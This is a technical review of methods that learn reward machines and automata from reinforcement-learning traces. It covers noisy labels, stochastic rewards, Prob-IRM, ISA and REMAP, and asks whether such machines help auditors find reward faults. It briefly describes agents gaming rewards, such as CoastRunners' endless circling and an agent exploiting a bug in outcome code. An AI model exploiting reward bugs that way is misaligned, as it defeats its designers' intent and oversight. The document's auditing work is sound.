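An auditor would therefore do best with both machines. The reward-fitted one uses as few states as possible to show what earns reward, and the observation-fitted one helps to show how often the agent can earn it. The one-state cookie machine is the clearest of the three for someone checking the reward, but Toro Icarte and colleagues say that machines like it have "limited utility", which is true for an agent that needs memory.

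### Results in three tasks

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. Each took place in three rooms and a hallway, and each action failed 5 percent of the time. The cookie task had episodes of 5,000 steps. In the symbol task, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol the agent should go to and sometimes which room it is in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and -1 for reaching a wrong one. In the two-keys task, the agent has to open two doors to reach some coffee. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time.

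The learner began with 200,000 steps of random behaviour and could use up to ten states. The comparison methods were A3C, ACER and PPO, each with a recurrent neural network as memory, and DDQN, which received the last ten observations. All four also received the labelling function's output.

Agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close to one in the symbol task. In the two-keys task, the training method that uses the averaged rewards found considerably better policies than the one that does not. None of the comparison methods made much progress on any task, even though the graphs plot their best result from any run at each point and only the median of 30 runs for the learned machines.

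These experiments measured the reward that agents collected per 10,000 training steps. The results are good evidence that the machines work as memory, but they do not show whether the machines help people audit a reward, because the paper reports no test in which people read the machines, and nobody planted a fault in any of the rewards.

The symbol task probably has the same problem as the coffee task, even though its reward depends on a sign that the agent saw earlier. The learner probably recorded the sign because it stays in the orange room, so remembering it helps predict what the agent will see if it goes back. If the sign vanished after one look, the reward would depend on it just as much, but the objective would do little to make the learner record it.

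### DeepSynth and Montezuma's Revenge

*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) also builds an automaton without fitting it to rewards. Its best-known test is the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to reach a key, which earns a reward of 100, and then open a door, which earns another 300. Random play almost never reaches the key. Until it does, every trace has a reward of 0, and a learner that fits rewards needs only a one-state machine that always outputs 0.

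DeepSynth uses the objects on the screen instead. An image segmentation program picks them out, and an event occurs when the character's pixels overlap with an object, such as the rope. Each trace is the sequence of objects the character touched. The synthesis program looks for the smallest automaton that accepts the traces. Such an automaton could easily accept too much, so the program also rules out any pair of consecutive events that does not appear in the traces. The agent receives a small bonus when it touches an object for the first time in an episode, which encourages it to explore and so extend the automaton.

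With this method, the agent found the key and opened the door. Earlier methods that infer reward machines made no progress on the game. DeepSynth without the bonus also made no progress, so the automaton alone was not enough.

The automaton also showed a shortcut that its makers had not expected. The agent had skipped the middle ladder and jumped straight to the rope, which Hasanbeig and colleagues say is not obvious even to a human player. People did learn something from an inferred automaton here, but it was how the agent reached the key. The game gives a reward of 100 for the key by any route. The arrows in DeepSynth's diagram carry no rewards, so the diagram could not have shown whether the game also rewarded something it should not.

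A DeepSynth automaton can also have more states than the task requires. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the two numbers in 22 smaller test tasks. The numbers matched in 17, but the learned automaton had more states in five of the seven tasks based on the game Minecraft. For bringing wood to a craft table, it had six states where the task needs three. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that alternative routes in the automaton do no harm in training, because the agent stops using the worse ones once rewards arrive. A reader of the diagram still has to work out which routes matter.

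Each new version of the automaton contains the whole of the previous one, so a reviewer who has checked an earlier version needs to read only the additions. The machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues learn, by contrast, can change completely from one version to the next.

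## Extra states caused by wrong labels, noise and thin data

Some extra states in a learned machine describe the environment, as in the cookie task. Others are spurious and come from detectors that report the wrong events, rewards that vary at random, or gaps in the traces. Reviewers who mistake a spurious state for part of the reward will report a fault that does not exist, but if they get used to ignoring odd states, they may miss a real fault.

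### One false obstacle

Verginis and colleagues use a grid of ten cells to show how easily the learner fails. A robot starts at the top left and gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering a cell with an obstacle, and 0 otherwise.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | coffee | | (false obstacle) | |
| Bottom row | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

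The detector's only mistake is to report an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row, which is empty. This makes two routes indistinguishable, both of which collect the coffee and go on to the third cell of the top row.

- Route A continues to the fourth cell and steps down into the office. It meets no real obstacle and earns 1.
- Route B steps down from the third cell, crosses a real obstacle and enters the office from the side. It earns 0.

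In both cases the detector returns the same sequence: nothing, coffee, nothing, obstacle, office. The rewards differ, but a reward machine gives only one sequence of rewards for a given sequence of events, so no machine of any size fits both traces. A learner that searches by adding one state at a time will never find a solution.

Verginis and colleagues' second route goes straight down from the coffee and along the bottom row, producing the observations "nothing, coffee, obstacle, obstacle, office". This sequence matches Route A's only after the learner deletes empty and repeated observations. If the learner keeps them, a machine can separate the two routes, but the result is misleading. A third trace could have the robot reach the office along the bottom row without coffee and earn 0. One of the smallest machines that fits all three traces then has two states. Each obstacle switches it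 from one state to the other, and reaching the office earns a reward only in the second.

In this diagram, the robot earns its reward by reaching the office after an odd number of obstacles, with or without coffee. A reviewer would reasonably take this for a serious fault in the reward. The traces appear to support this reading, because every successful delivery in this grid passes through the mislabelled cell.

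Verginis and colleagues deal with the problem by learning the labels too. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each event in each cell, updates it after every observation, and treats an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5. When the probabilities have changed enough, the algorithm discards the machine, the stored traces and the value estimates, and starts again. Parać and colleagues point out that the method works only if each cell always has the same events.

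Verginis and colleagues tested the algorithm on floor plans of houses, where the agent had to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. When the algorithm updated its labels, it inferred a machine in all 75 plans, and the median run converged after 40,100 to 48,900 steps, depending on the sensor model. Without updates, the labels stayed as random as they began. The researchers dropped 12 plans from this condition because inference took unreasonably long, and in the other 63 the median run needed 189,900 steps. On a harder task, which they tried in seven plans, the algorithm never produced a machine without updates.

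They also limited the machine to four states and the sample to 20 traces. If the search reaches the limit, training continues with the last machine that fitted. This is sensible for training, but the machine's diagram doesn't show a reviewer that later traces contradict it.

### Rewards that vary at random

Noise in the reward causes the same kind of conflict even when every label is right. Suppose the coffee robot's pickup bonus varies slightly around 0.1, and the log contains two traces:

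- coffee, office, with rewards 0.08 and 1;
- coffee, tip, with rewards 0.12 and 0.

The traces begin with the same event but give different rewards for it. A machine has to output the bonus before it reads the second event, so it cannot use later events to decide whether to give the bonus, and an exact learner fails.

If the traces differ before the noisy reward, the learner can fit them, but only by memorising the noise. Walking two steps to the coffee produces a different sequence from walking three, so a machine can count the empty steps and give each sequence its own bonus. A state can hold only one reward for each set of events, so 20 pickups with 20 different bonuses require at least 20 states, while the real reward needs three. In the diagram, this would look like a long row of states with similar arrows and slightly different numbers.

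*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) replaces the single number on each arrow with a probability distribution. The learner needs a bound ε, set in advance, on how far a reward can be from its mean. A trace fits the machine if every reward *r* satisfies |*r* − μ| ≤ ε, where μ is the mean on the arrow. When a reward falls outside the bound, the learner first tries shifting the means and looks for a new structure only if no shift works. Afterwards it runs the logged traces through the machine and sets each mean halfway between the lowest and highest rewards recorded on that arrow.

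The experiments compared the stochastic learner with two others, over ten runs each. One was the exact learner of Xu and colleagues, and the other replayed each counterexample several times and averaged the rewards before fitting an ordinary machine. In the first task, a robot collects equipment, digs up gold or platinum, and sells it at a price that fluctuates. The stochastic learner reached the best policy soonest, the averaging learner was slower, and the exact learner timed out while trying larger and larger machines. In the second task, a simulated farm, the averaging learner got stuck because the same sequence of steps hardly ever occurred twice, and the exact learner timed out again. With the noise removed, all three did equally well on both tasks.

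The bound can hide faults, because one noisy arrow sets the tolerance for the whole machine. Suppose the coffee robot's delivery reward ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so ε is 0.5. The designer wants to deduct 0.4 for every trampled plant, but the code deducts it only for the first. Without noise, an exact learner would add a state to record that later plants bring no deduction, which would reveal the fault. The tolerant learner can put both cases on a single arrow with a mean of −0.2, so the reviewer sees a mild penalty that seems to apply to every plant.

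Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases from their convergence proof by assuming that any two reward distributions that fit inside one interval of width 2ε have the same mean. This assumption may hold for many sensors and markets, but a reward fault can easily violate it. As with averaged rewards, showing the lowest and highest values, which this learner already computes, would reveal the problem.

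### Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM, which Parać and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves rewards alone and deals with uncertain events. Parac and colleagues published an extended version in October 2026. Both work roughly as follows:

1. Each event has a sensor with a known error rate, and Bayes' rule converts a reading into a probability. In an office of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time still gives only a 65 percent probability of coffee when it fires, because so many cells have none.
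2. The learner draws several possible traces from these probabilities. About 35 percent of them will omit that coffee.
3. Each drawn trace becomes an example with a penalty, which grows with the number of times the same trace was drawn. The outcome (goal, dead-end or incomplete) is always known for certain.
4. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, looks for the machine with the lowest score. The score is the length of the rules plus the penalties of all examples the machine gets wrong.
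5. Relearning starts when the machine's predicted outcomes have been too far from the real ones on average. A single contradictory trace is not enough.

The fourth step keeps the machine small. Parac and colleagues illustrate it with two examples that a rule of length 2 can explain. If the learner must explain both, it keeps the rule. If each example it gets wrong adds a penalty of 1, the learner does better with no rule, because it then gets only one example wrong and scores 1 instead of 2.

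The 2024 experiments used three office tasks: coffee, coffee and mail, and visiting four locations in order. Parać and colleagues first added noise only to the sensors for the events that come first in each task, so that a report from one of these sensors was correct 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time. Agents that learned their machines often did as well as those with hand-written machines after a similar number of episodes, except at the highest noise level in the coffee-and-mail task and the two highest in the four-location task. In the coffee-and-mail case, many agents relearned their machine near the end of training and had too little time to adapt.

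The coffee task was much harder when every sensor was noisy. At 50 percent, the experiments did not finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues give 75 percent as a soft limit for reliable use.

These results measure the reward that agents collected. The 2024 paper does not report how many machines had the correct structure, and its abstract calls them "potentially imperfect". The October 2026 version adds neural-network policies and continuous environments. Its main results also measure performance, which was roughly level with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent network. A reviewer cannot tell from either set of results how often to expect a spurious transition.

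Prob-IRM also cannot reveal some faults. The 2024 version assumes a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the later version adds −1 for a dead end. Prob-IRM learns which traces succeed, not the reward for each step, so the pickup bonus in the coffee example could never appear in its diagram.

### Arrows without traces and observations without a record

Thin data produces spurious transitions even when labels and rewards are perfect. The formula that Corazza and colleagues give to their solver requires a next state for every pairing of a state with a possible set of events, but the traces constrain only the pairings that occurred.

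Even for the coffee robot, the traces can leave many transitions undetermined. Its machine has two states before delivery, and four events can form 16 different sets, which makes 32 combinations of state and event set. If no two events ever coincide in the traces, at most 10 of these combinations occur. The solver can send each of the other 22 to any of three states, so 3²², or about 31 billion, machines fit the traces equally well. The traces don't determine the rewards on those transitions either. One of these machines might give a reward of 1 whenever coffee and a plant appear in the same step, which a reviewer could mistake for a bug in the reward.

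Other learners fill the gaps by a fixed convention, such as the sink in the coffee example. In Prob-IRM, an event that matches no arrow leaves the state unchanged. Because shorter rules score better, events that never mattered in the traces tend to have no arrow. A reviewer needs to know which convention the learner follows before interpreting an arrow or its absence.

Deleting observations causes a different problem. The 2024 version of Prob-IRM merges identical consecutive observations. The 2026 version deletes empty observations first and then merges. A robot that visits the coffee machine, walks away and comes back produces the observations coffee, nothing, coffee. The 2024 version keeps all three, but the 2026 version reduces them to a single coffee, so two visits look like one.

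Merging consecutive repeats of an event into one entry saves time and usually does no harm, because many tasks do not depend on how often an event happens in a row. But reward hacking often depends on repetition. If "target hit" were the only event in CoastRunners, the boat's endless circling would be recorded as one entry, and a machine learned from such traces could not show that the agent was scoring repeatedly.

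Deletion can also make consistent data contradictory. If the reward code required two visits to the coffee machine before a delivery counted, traces with one visit and traces with two would become identical but have different outcomes. An exact learner would find no machine that fits both, and Prob-IRM would treat the outcome with less weight as noise. Relearning from the original traces would reveal that deletion caused the conflict.

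### Growth as an alarm

Designers could automatically monitor whether a machine keeps growing, which is a sign that something may be wrong, though a less informative one than it looks.

A learned automaton normally gains states early in training, as when the one for the coffee task went from one state to three. It also needs an extra state when the reward has a real extra condition.

Some labelling errors add no states to the learned machine. Verginis and colleagues describe a task in which the robot may bring either coffee or water, and the detector reports water as coffee. A machine can still fit every trace, because the two drinks earn the same reward. The machine is wrong about water, but the error can't be detected from its size. A slow search would also have been an unreliable warning of bad labels, because in their floor plans inference ran unreasonably long in only 12 of the 75 cases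 with random labels.

Even when growth in the number of states indicates a problem, it does not show the cause. Suppose the sequence coffee, office receives a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. A plant detector may have missed a plant, the reward may be random, or the reward may depend on something that has no event, such as whether the cup has a lid. The learner receives the same two traces in all three cases. The third case matters most to someone auditing the reward, because the designer may not know that the code checks for a lid.

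A stochastic machine does not add states because of noise within the bound, so a new state is better evidence of a detector error or an unnamed condition than it would be with a learner that doesn't tolerate noise. Prob-IRM also tolerates isolated contradictions of every other kind, so its machine can stay small while it gets more examples wrong. For Prob-IRM, the number of wrong examples would be better to monitor than the number of states.

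### Checks that separate the causes

A designer with access to the environment and the full log can narrow down the causes of extra states. None of the papers above tests the checks in the table as a way to audit a reward, so the table's entries are expectations based on how the learners work.

| Cause | Repeating the same route | Relearning on fresh traces |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong in one place | same events, same reward | odd part usually returns |
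| Detector wrong at random | events change, reward stays | odd part changes or disappears |
| Random reward | events stay, reward changes | odd part changes |
| Unnamed condition | same events and reward, if the route fixes the condition | odd part usually returns |
| Free choice by the solver | result may contradict the arrow | odd part may change |
| Real fault in the reward | reward matches the machine | odd part returns if its traces are common |

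In the ten-cell grid, replaying Route A always gives a reward of 1, and replaying Route B always gives 0, so the reward is not random. The cause must then be a faulty detector or a condition that has no event. Inspecting the fourth cell shows no obstacle, so the detector is at fault. If the labels had been right, the designer would next compare the raw observations on the two routes, add an event for whatever differs, and relearn the machine. A smaller machine would support the diagnosis of a missing event.

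Replaying a counterexample requires an environment that the designer can reset and a robot that follows the same path each time. The robot in the mining task sometimes slips, so it may not repeat its path. The averaging learner used 20 replays for each counterexample in that task, but it could not collect five on the farm. The distinction between noise and an unnamed condition also depends partly on what people choose to measure, since a fluctuating market price is treated as noise if nobody measures it.

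A program can run the log through the machine and mark each arrow with the number of traces that support it. An arrow with no supporting traces is either an arbitrary choice by the solver or a default. An arrow with one or two may come from a sensor error. A high count doesn't guarantee that an arrow is correct, because some detectors make the same mistake every time. In the ten-cell grid, for example, every successful delivery supports the false obstacle.

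The designer can split the log at random and learn a machine from each half. Transitions that appear in both machines are less likely to be accidents of the sample. However, a rare fault may also appear in only one. If only three traces show a fault, there is about a 1 in 8 chance that a given half contains none of them, and with one trace the chance is 1 in 2. A transition that appears in only one machine therefore needs a test in the environment before anyone dismisses it.

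Using the machine to guide the agent also tests the machine. Parać and colleagues found that agents learned faster when they received extra rewards for following the current machine. Part of their explanation is that an agent acting on a wrong machine is more likely to produce traces that contradict it.

### When a rare fault looks like noise

A learner that fits every trace exactly would add a real fault to the machine after a single trace, but it would also add every sensor error. A learner that tolerates errors can leave out the real fault as well as the sensor errors.

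Suppose the office robot can also pick up mail, and a bug in the outcome code counts a mail delivery as a coffee delivery. The log yields 1,000 goal examples, and three of them contain the sequence "mail, office". The bug could have produced these three, but so could a real coffee delivery in which one sensor missed the coffee and another wrongly reported mail. To represent the bug, the learned machine needs an extra arrow, which takes at least two rules and so adds at least 2 to the score. Leaving the three examples unexplained adds only 0.3, at a penalty of 0.1 each. Prob-IRM would therefore leave out the arrow until more than 20 of the 1,000 examples showed the bug.

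By then the agent may already be exploiting the bug. The 2026 version can lose such traces even earlier, because it discards examples with penalties below a threshold before the search begins.

Parac and colleagues recognise that their method may ignore rare but valid behaviour, so they generate additional examples from the current machine. A program lists every path to the accepting and rejecting states, takes all the subsequences of each path, and labels them with the outcome the machine predicts. This preserves rare behaviour that an earlier machine captured, but it cannot help with a fault that no machine has contained. It may also protect spurious arrows, because the examples generated from such an arrow count in favour of keeping it. The weight of these examples is adjustable, so an auditor could set it to zero and see which arrows remain.

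An easier safeguard is to keep the rejected examples. ILASP has to find the examples a machine gets wrong to compute that machine's score, so a program could print them next to the diagram, along with any examples that fell below the threshold. In the mail case, the designer would see three successful deliveries without coffee. The designer could then watch the robot carry mail to the office once to find out whether the sensors or the outcome code had caused them.

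## Learned and hand-written machines in the office tasks

When sensors and rewards are free of noise, a learner can fit every trace exactly, which allows a fair comparison with a machine that a person wrote for the same task. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison in the office grid. Its system, ISA, learns an automaton while the agent trains. The automaton's arrows carry no rewards, so it cannot show the coffee robot's pickup bonus. It does show what counts as success or failure, and it can include a prohibition.

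### How ISA finds the smallest automaton

At every step the environment reports whether the episode has ended and whether the agent has reached the goal. These two signals sort traces into the same three types as in Prob-IRM: goal, dead-end and incomplete. The automaton must be in the accepting state if the episode has ended at the goal, in the rejecting state if it has ended anywhere else, and in neither while the episode is running. At the first mismatch, ISA stores the trace as a counterexample, stops the episode and learns a new automaton.

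Each arrow carries a condition on events, such as "coffee and not office". The setting κ limits how many arrows may lead from one state to another. The search begins with a start state, an accepting state and a rejecting state. ILASP, the rule learner that Prob-IRM also uses, looks for the smallest set of arrow rules that classifies every stored trace correctly. If no such set exists, ISA adds a state and runs the search again.

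The learned machine has the fewest states possible for the chosen κ, but that number may change with κ. Suppose the robot may bring either coffee or water. With κ = 2, two arrows can lead to a single state for carrying a drink, but with κ = 1, the value used in all the experiments, each drink needs its own state. A reader might then wrongly think that the task treats coffee and water differently.

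### Rewards and learning costs

The three office tasks were the same as in the Prob-IRM experiments, and breaking a decoration ended the episode. The agent trained on 50 randomly generated grids for 10,000 episodes of at most 250 steps. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tried five training methods, each with both learned and hand-written automata, and averaged the rewards over 20 runs.

The learned automata led to nearly the same rewards as the hand-written ones. Training was sometimes slower because the agent started without a good automaton and had to learn one along the way. The delay was clearest in the four-location task, where ISA relearned the automaton several times before it stopped changing.

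The averages below are for one of the five training methods.

| Task | States in smallest automaton | Learning time | Goal traces | Dead-end traces | Incomplete traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 0.4 s | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Coffee and mail | 6 | 18.9 s | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| Four locations | 6 | 163.2 s | 1.6 | 15.2 | 38.1 |

The traces average only 5.5 observations even in the four-location task, so a patient reviewer could read both an automaton's diagram and all the evidence behind it.

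Automata for harder tasks take much longer to learn. In a crafting game, the automaton for making a plank took 0.2 seconds to learn, while the one for getting a gem needed 117 traces and more than an hour and a half. For the gem, 9 of the 20 runs exceeded the two-hour limit for a single search. Hand-written automata did clearly better on the hardest crafting tasks, partly because each run that exceeded the limit counted as zero reward.

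### Equal reward, different meaning

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues conclude from the similar rewards that the learned automata "properly represent the subgoal structure of the tasks". The rewards support only the weaker claim that the automata help an agent reach the goal in the grids where it trained.

Their own paper contains a counterexample. In one grid, the robot cannot reach the office without first passing the coffee machine. If ISA trains on that grid alone, its automaton requires the robot to reach the office but not to get coffee. A robot that follows this automaton still collects the full reward because it picks up coffee on the way. Training on many grids is meant to prevent this, but it works only if some grid has a route to the office that avoids the coffee machine.

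A badly chosen event can be even more harmful. If the list includes an event for "goal achieved", an automaton with a single arrow for that event, from the start to the accepting state, classifies every goal trace and every incomplete trace correctly without specifying what the goal is. To rule out this automaton, the learner would need examples of traces that can't happen, such as one that begins with "goal achieved", and the agent cannot collect those by acting.

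The ordinary coffee automaton also differs from the four-arrow machine at the beginning of this report:

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | coffee and not office | Carrying coffee |
| Start | coffee and office | Accepting |
| Start | decoration and not coffee | Rejecting |
| Carrying coffee | office | Accepting |
| Carrying coffee | decoration and not office | Rejecting |

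The second row covers grids that have the coffee machine and the office in the same cell. The third row is easier to misread. Taken literally, it allows the robot to break a decoration, but only at the coffee machine.

That exception is an unintended effect of how ISA builds automata. ISA requires any two arrows from one state to different states to be mutually exclusive, so one must require an event that the other forbids. The three arrows from the start contain six such conditions. Making a decoration fatal everywhere would take seven, and ILASP returns the shorter version. For the two arrows from Carrying coffee, both versions take three conditions, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The traces don't favor either version, because the generated grids never put a decoration in the same cell as another event. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that the "not" conditions usually come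 from the exclusion requirement and give little information about the subgoals.

The experiments also ruled out automata with cycles, a setting that would matter more to an auditor. This was harmless in the experiments because none of the tasks needed a cycle. But if the coffee robot can tip out its coffee and fetch more, an automaton without cycles needs two more states for every refill in the traces. The diagram becomes a long chain, so the cycle test finds no cycle.

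### Where the prohibition comes from

Breaking a decoration in these tasks earned a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary step. The prohibition was instead in the rule that ended the episode. ISA learns its rejecting state only from dead-end traces. Without such traces, it leaves the rejecting state out of the search to save time. The crafting tasks had no dead ends, so their automata could not contain any prohibition.

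If the designer forgets to end the episode when a decoration breaks, the smallest automaton for the coffee task has only three states: Start, Carrying coffee and Accepting. More episodes would also fit this automaton, so they would not reveal the mistake.

A hand-written machine can do better here. In one of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' two main training approaches, the agent learns from rewards that the automaton generates, and it gets a reward of 1 only on entering the accepting state. If the designer supplies the four-state machine and switches relearning off, an agent that breaks a decoration stays in the rejecting state and gets no reward, even though the environment would let it continue. The agent therefore learns to avoid the decorations. With relearning on, the first broken decoration would produce a counterexample, because the automaton would be in the rejecting state while the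 episode was still running. ISA would then learn a new automaton without the prohibition.

A hand-written prohibition also applies from the first episode, but ISA can learn the rejecting state only after the robot has broken a decoration. In both cases, the robot may break decorations while it explores.

The signal can also be wrong in the other direction. Some environment code reports a time limit as the end of the episode, and ISA would then label a robot that ran out of time as a dead end. If that robot had passed only the mail room, the automaton might learn to prohibit mail. Once another robot passed the mail room and kept going, the same trace would be labelled both a dead end and incomplete. No automaton fits both labels, so ISA would keep adding states until the search timed out, which would make the fault hard to overlook.

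Reviewers may have trouble finding the rule that ends an episode. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers closely and found only one that thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. A reviewer who reads only the reward function can miss a prohibition or assume one that doesn't exist.

### Finding the shortest difference

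Since equal rewards do not establish equal meaning, a better comparison feeds the same events to both machines and looks for different outputs. The standard method is a breadth-first search, which tries all short traces before any longer one:

1. Put both machines in their start states and place this pair of states in a queue.
2. Take the first pair from the queue and try every event on it.
3. If the outputs differ, stop and return the events that led there.
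4. Otherwise, add the new pair of states to the end of the queue, unless it has been there before.

If the queue becomes empty, the machines agree on every possible trace. The search always finishes because the number of pairs is at most the product of the two machines' state counts.

We can apply this to the coffee task using the intended four-state machine and a learned machine that lacks only the plant penalty. The events are coffee, office and plant, and they occur one at a time.

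| Shortest trace to the pair | Intended machine | Learned machine | Different reward on the next event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | No coffee | No coffee | no |
| coffee | Carrying coffee | Carrying coffee | no |
| plant | Failed | No coffee | no |
| coffee, office | Delivered | Delivered | no |
| coffee, plant | Failed | Carrying coffee | yes, on office |

After checking five of the twelve possible pairs, the program returns the sequence coffee, plant, office, for which the intended machine gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and the learned machine gives 0, 0, 1. The designer can examine these three events instead of comparing two diagrams, and nobody had to write a separate rule about plants.

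Finding the missing constraint takes longer with the machine learned from the original faulty reward, which also has the pickup bonus and the tip event. The first comparison stops at "coffee", where the intended machine gives a reward of 0 and the learned machine gives 0.1. The designer added that bonus on purpose, so the designer adds it to the intended machine too and runs the program again. The second comparison stops at "plant, coffee", because the learned machine gives the bonus after a plant has been trampled and the intended machine doesn't. This difference reveals the missing constraint, so the designer repairs the reward code and learns a new machine from it.

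The third comparison returns the trace coffee, tip, coffee. The learned machine gives the bonus twice. The hand-written machine gives it once, but only because the designer drew it before thinking about tipping, so the tip event leaves it in the Carrying coffee state. It would also give a reward of 1 for bringing an empty cup to the office. The trace therefore reveals both the tipping loop and a mistake in the hand-written machine.

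Some differences don't matter, such as one the program would quickly report for the ISA coffee automaton, on a cell with both coffee and a decoration, which never occurs in the grids. The designer can restrict the search to sets of events that occur in the log, but this could hide rare combinations. The grid where every route passes the coffee machine is harder to handle, because the program would report that the learned automaton accepts a visit to the office without coffee, and the designer could not check this without building a second grid.

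### Mistakes in rewards that people write

The comparison is only as reliable as the hand-written machine, and a 2023 study gives direct evidence that experts write small rewards badly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to train an agent in a simple game. The agent moves on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scores a point for every step on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step.

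Participants chose an algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All but one added something to the score, although they could have used it alone as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each of the 30 participants' rewards and checked whether its true score matched the highest possible. 25 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards, or 53 percent of the total, did not express the task.

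One participant set the four rewards as follows:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the rewards seem to rank the situations sensibly. A hungry agent at the water earns 0.3 on most steps, and leaving is risky. In the worst layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty on only about 39 percent of trips (0.9⁹).

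As a reward machine, this reward needs only one state and four arrows, yet the person who wrote it did not see the fault. The transcripts suggest a reason, since 83 percent of participants chose rewards by ranking situations and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A reviewer with the same habit would probably approve a learned copy of this machine. This is an inference, because the study tested people on writing rewards, not on reviewing them. The risk that reviewers would miss the fault is another reason to have a program add up rewards along whole paths, as the cycle test does.

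The drinking reward and the coffee robot's pickup bonus are both given for a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes this as a recurring problem in hand-specified rewards and studies when it does the most harm.

Revising the reward did not reliably help. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward passed in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that clearly outperformed their final reward with at least one of three standard algorithms. Yet trial and error is the usual way to design rewards. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 practitioners had used it for their latest reward, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that it was used for all eight publications whose authors described their design process.

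The four-state coffee machine avoids most of this, because its only non-zero reward is for the delivery. It can still leave things out, as the tip event showed. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes listing every objective of the task, asking why each one matters, adding whatever the answers bring up, and repeating. This might help, but asking why the coffee should reach the office is unlikely to make anyone think of the plants, so the result depends heavily on the first list. Having a second person write the machine without seeing the reward code seems a better safeguard, since two people are less likely to forget the same thing.

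It may also matter whether people state a goal, as in an ISA automaton, or a set of rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) reports a user study on this question with people who had no AI expertise. The study covers both directing a system to behave as desired and predicting what behaviour a given specification will produce. Predicting is closer to the job of reviewing a learned machine, and someone who writes good specifications may not be good at it.

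### Learning from preferences

A learner can also use a person's judgements instead of the reward code. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents one such method, REMAP, which asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a preference query, the teacher says which of two sequences of events is better, or that they are equally good. In an equivalence query, the teacher sees a complete machine and says whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a sequence that the machine gets wrong and the right value for it.

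REMAP arranges the sequences in a table and assigns each a variable instead of a number. When the teacher judges two sequences equal, REMAP merges their variables. Once the table is complete enough to define states and transitions, a solver picks numbers for the variables that satisfy all the preferences, and REMAP submits the resulting machine to the teacher. Hsiung and colleagues prove that if the teacher's answers are exact, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine and the number of queries grows only polynomially.

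The argument that a learned machine can only copy the reward does not apply here, because the data come from the teacher. REMAP's choice of questions also helps with forgotten constraints. In the coffee task, suppose the teacher's first counterexample is coffee, office, with the value 1. REMAP extends the known sequences by every event on the list, including plant, and tests each extension followed by office. The table then covers 17 sequences, including coffee, plant, office. A designer who had never thought about plants would have to decide whether this sequence is as good as a delivery without damage. The list must still contain a plant event, but nobody has to remember the rule about plants.

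The designer's first answer is not enough to establish the full prohibition. If the designer gives the damaged delivery a lower value, the next machine only returns the robot to the start state after a plant. The Failed state appears only after another counterexample, such as the sequence coffee, plant, coffee, office.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on reward machines from two reinforcement learning domains and report that it learned correct machines from "consistent teachers". An exact equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences, so in practice the teacher has to be a program that already contains the true machine. The tests show that the algorithm works when every answer is right, but they do not show whether it would work with human teachers.

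When no exact check is possible, REMAP can have the teacher judge a random sample of sequences. By the same arithmetic as for the tipping loop, a machine that is wrong on 1 percent of such sequences has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 independent samples. A person could judge that many sequences, though the sample might contain few plants or none.

Wrong answers are a greater risk with a human teacher. Someone who looks only at the outcome might rate the sequences "coffee, plant, office" and "coffee, office" as equally good, since both end with coffee in the office. REMAP would then merge their values, and the learned machine would lack the plant penalty, just as the faulty reward did.

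## Learned automata that found faults in software and neural networks

REMAP queries a person. Similar learners can query a running program, and security researchers have used them this way for more than a decade. The resulting automaton copies the program's behaviour, including its mistakes, just as a learned reward machine copies its reward. In these studies, the copies led people to faults. None of the studies involved a reward, so they are evidence by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on what else the auditors had to work with.

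### State machines of TLS servers

TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. Before sending any data, the browser and server exchange a fixed sequence of messages, called the handshake, to agree on keys and prove the server's identity. A server should refuse messages that arrive out of order. *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations* (de Ruiter and Poll, 2015) reports state machines learned from nine TLS implementations to find out which message orders they accept.

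Their learner chooses which sequences to try, whereas the learner of Xu and colleagues has to wait for whatever the agent happens to do:

1. The learner starts with a list of message types and a command that resets the server. It sends a sequence of messages, records the replies and resets the server.
2. Once the replies define a next state for every message in every known state, the learner builds a machine that matches them.
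3. The learner sends more sequences and looks for one where the server's replies differ from the machine's. If it finds one, it uses this counterexample to correct the machine.
4. If it finds none, it stops.

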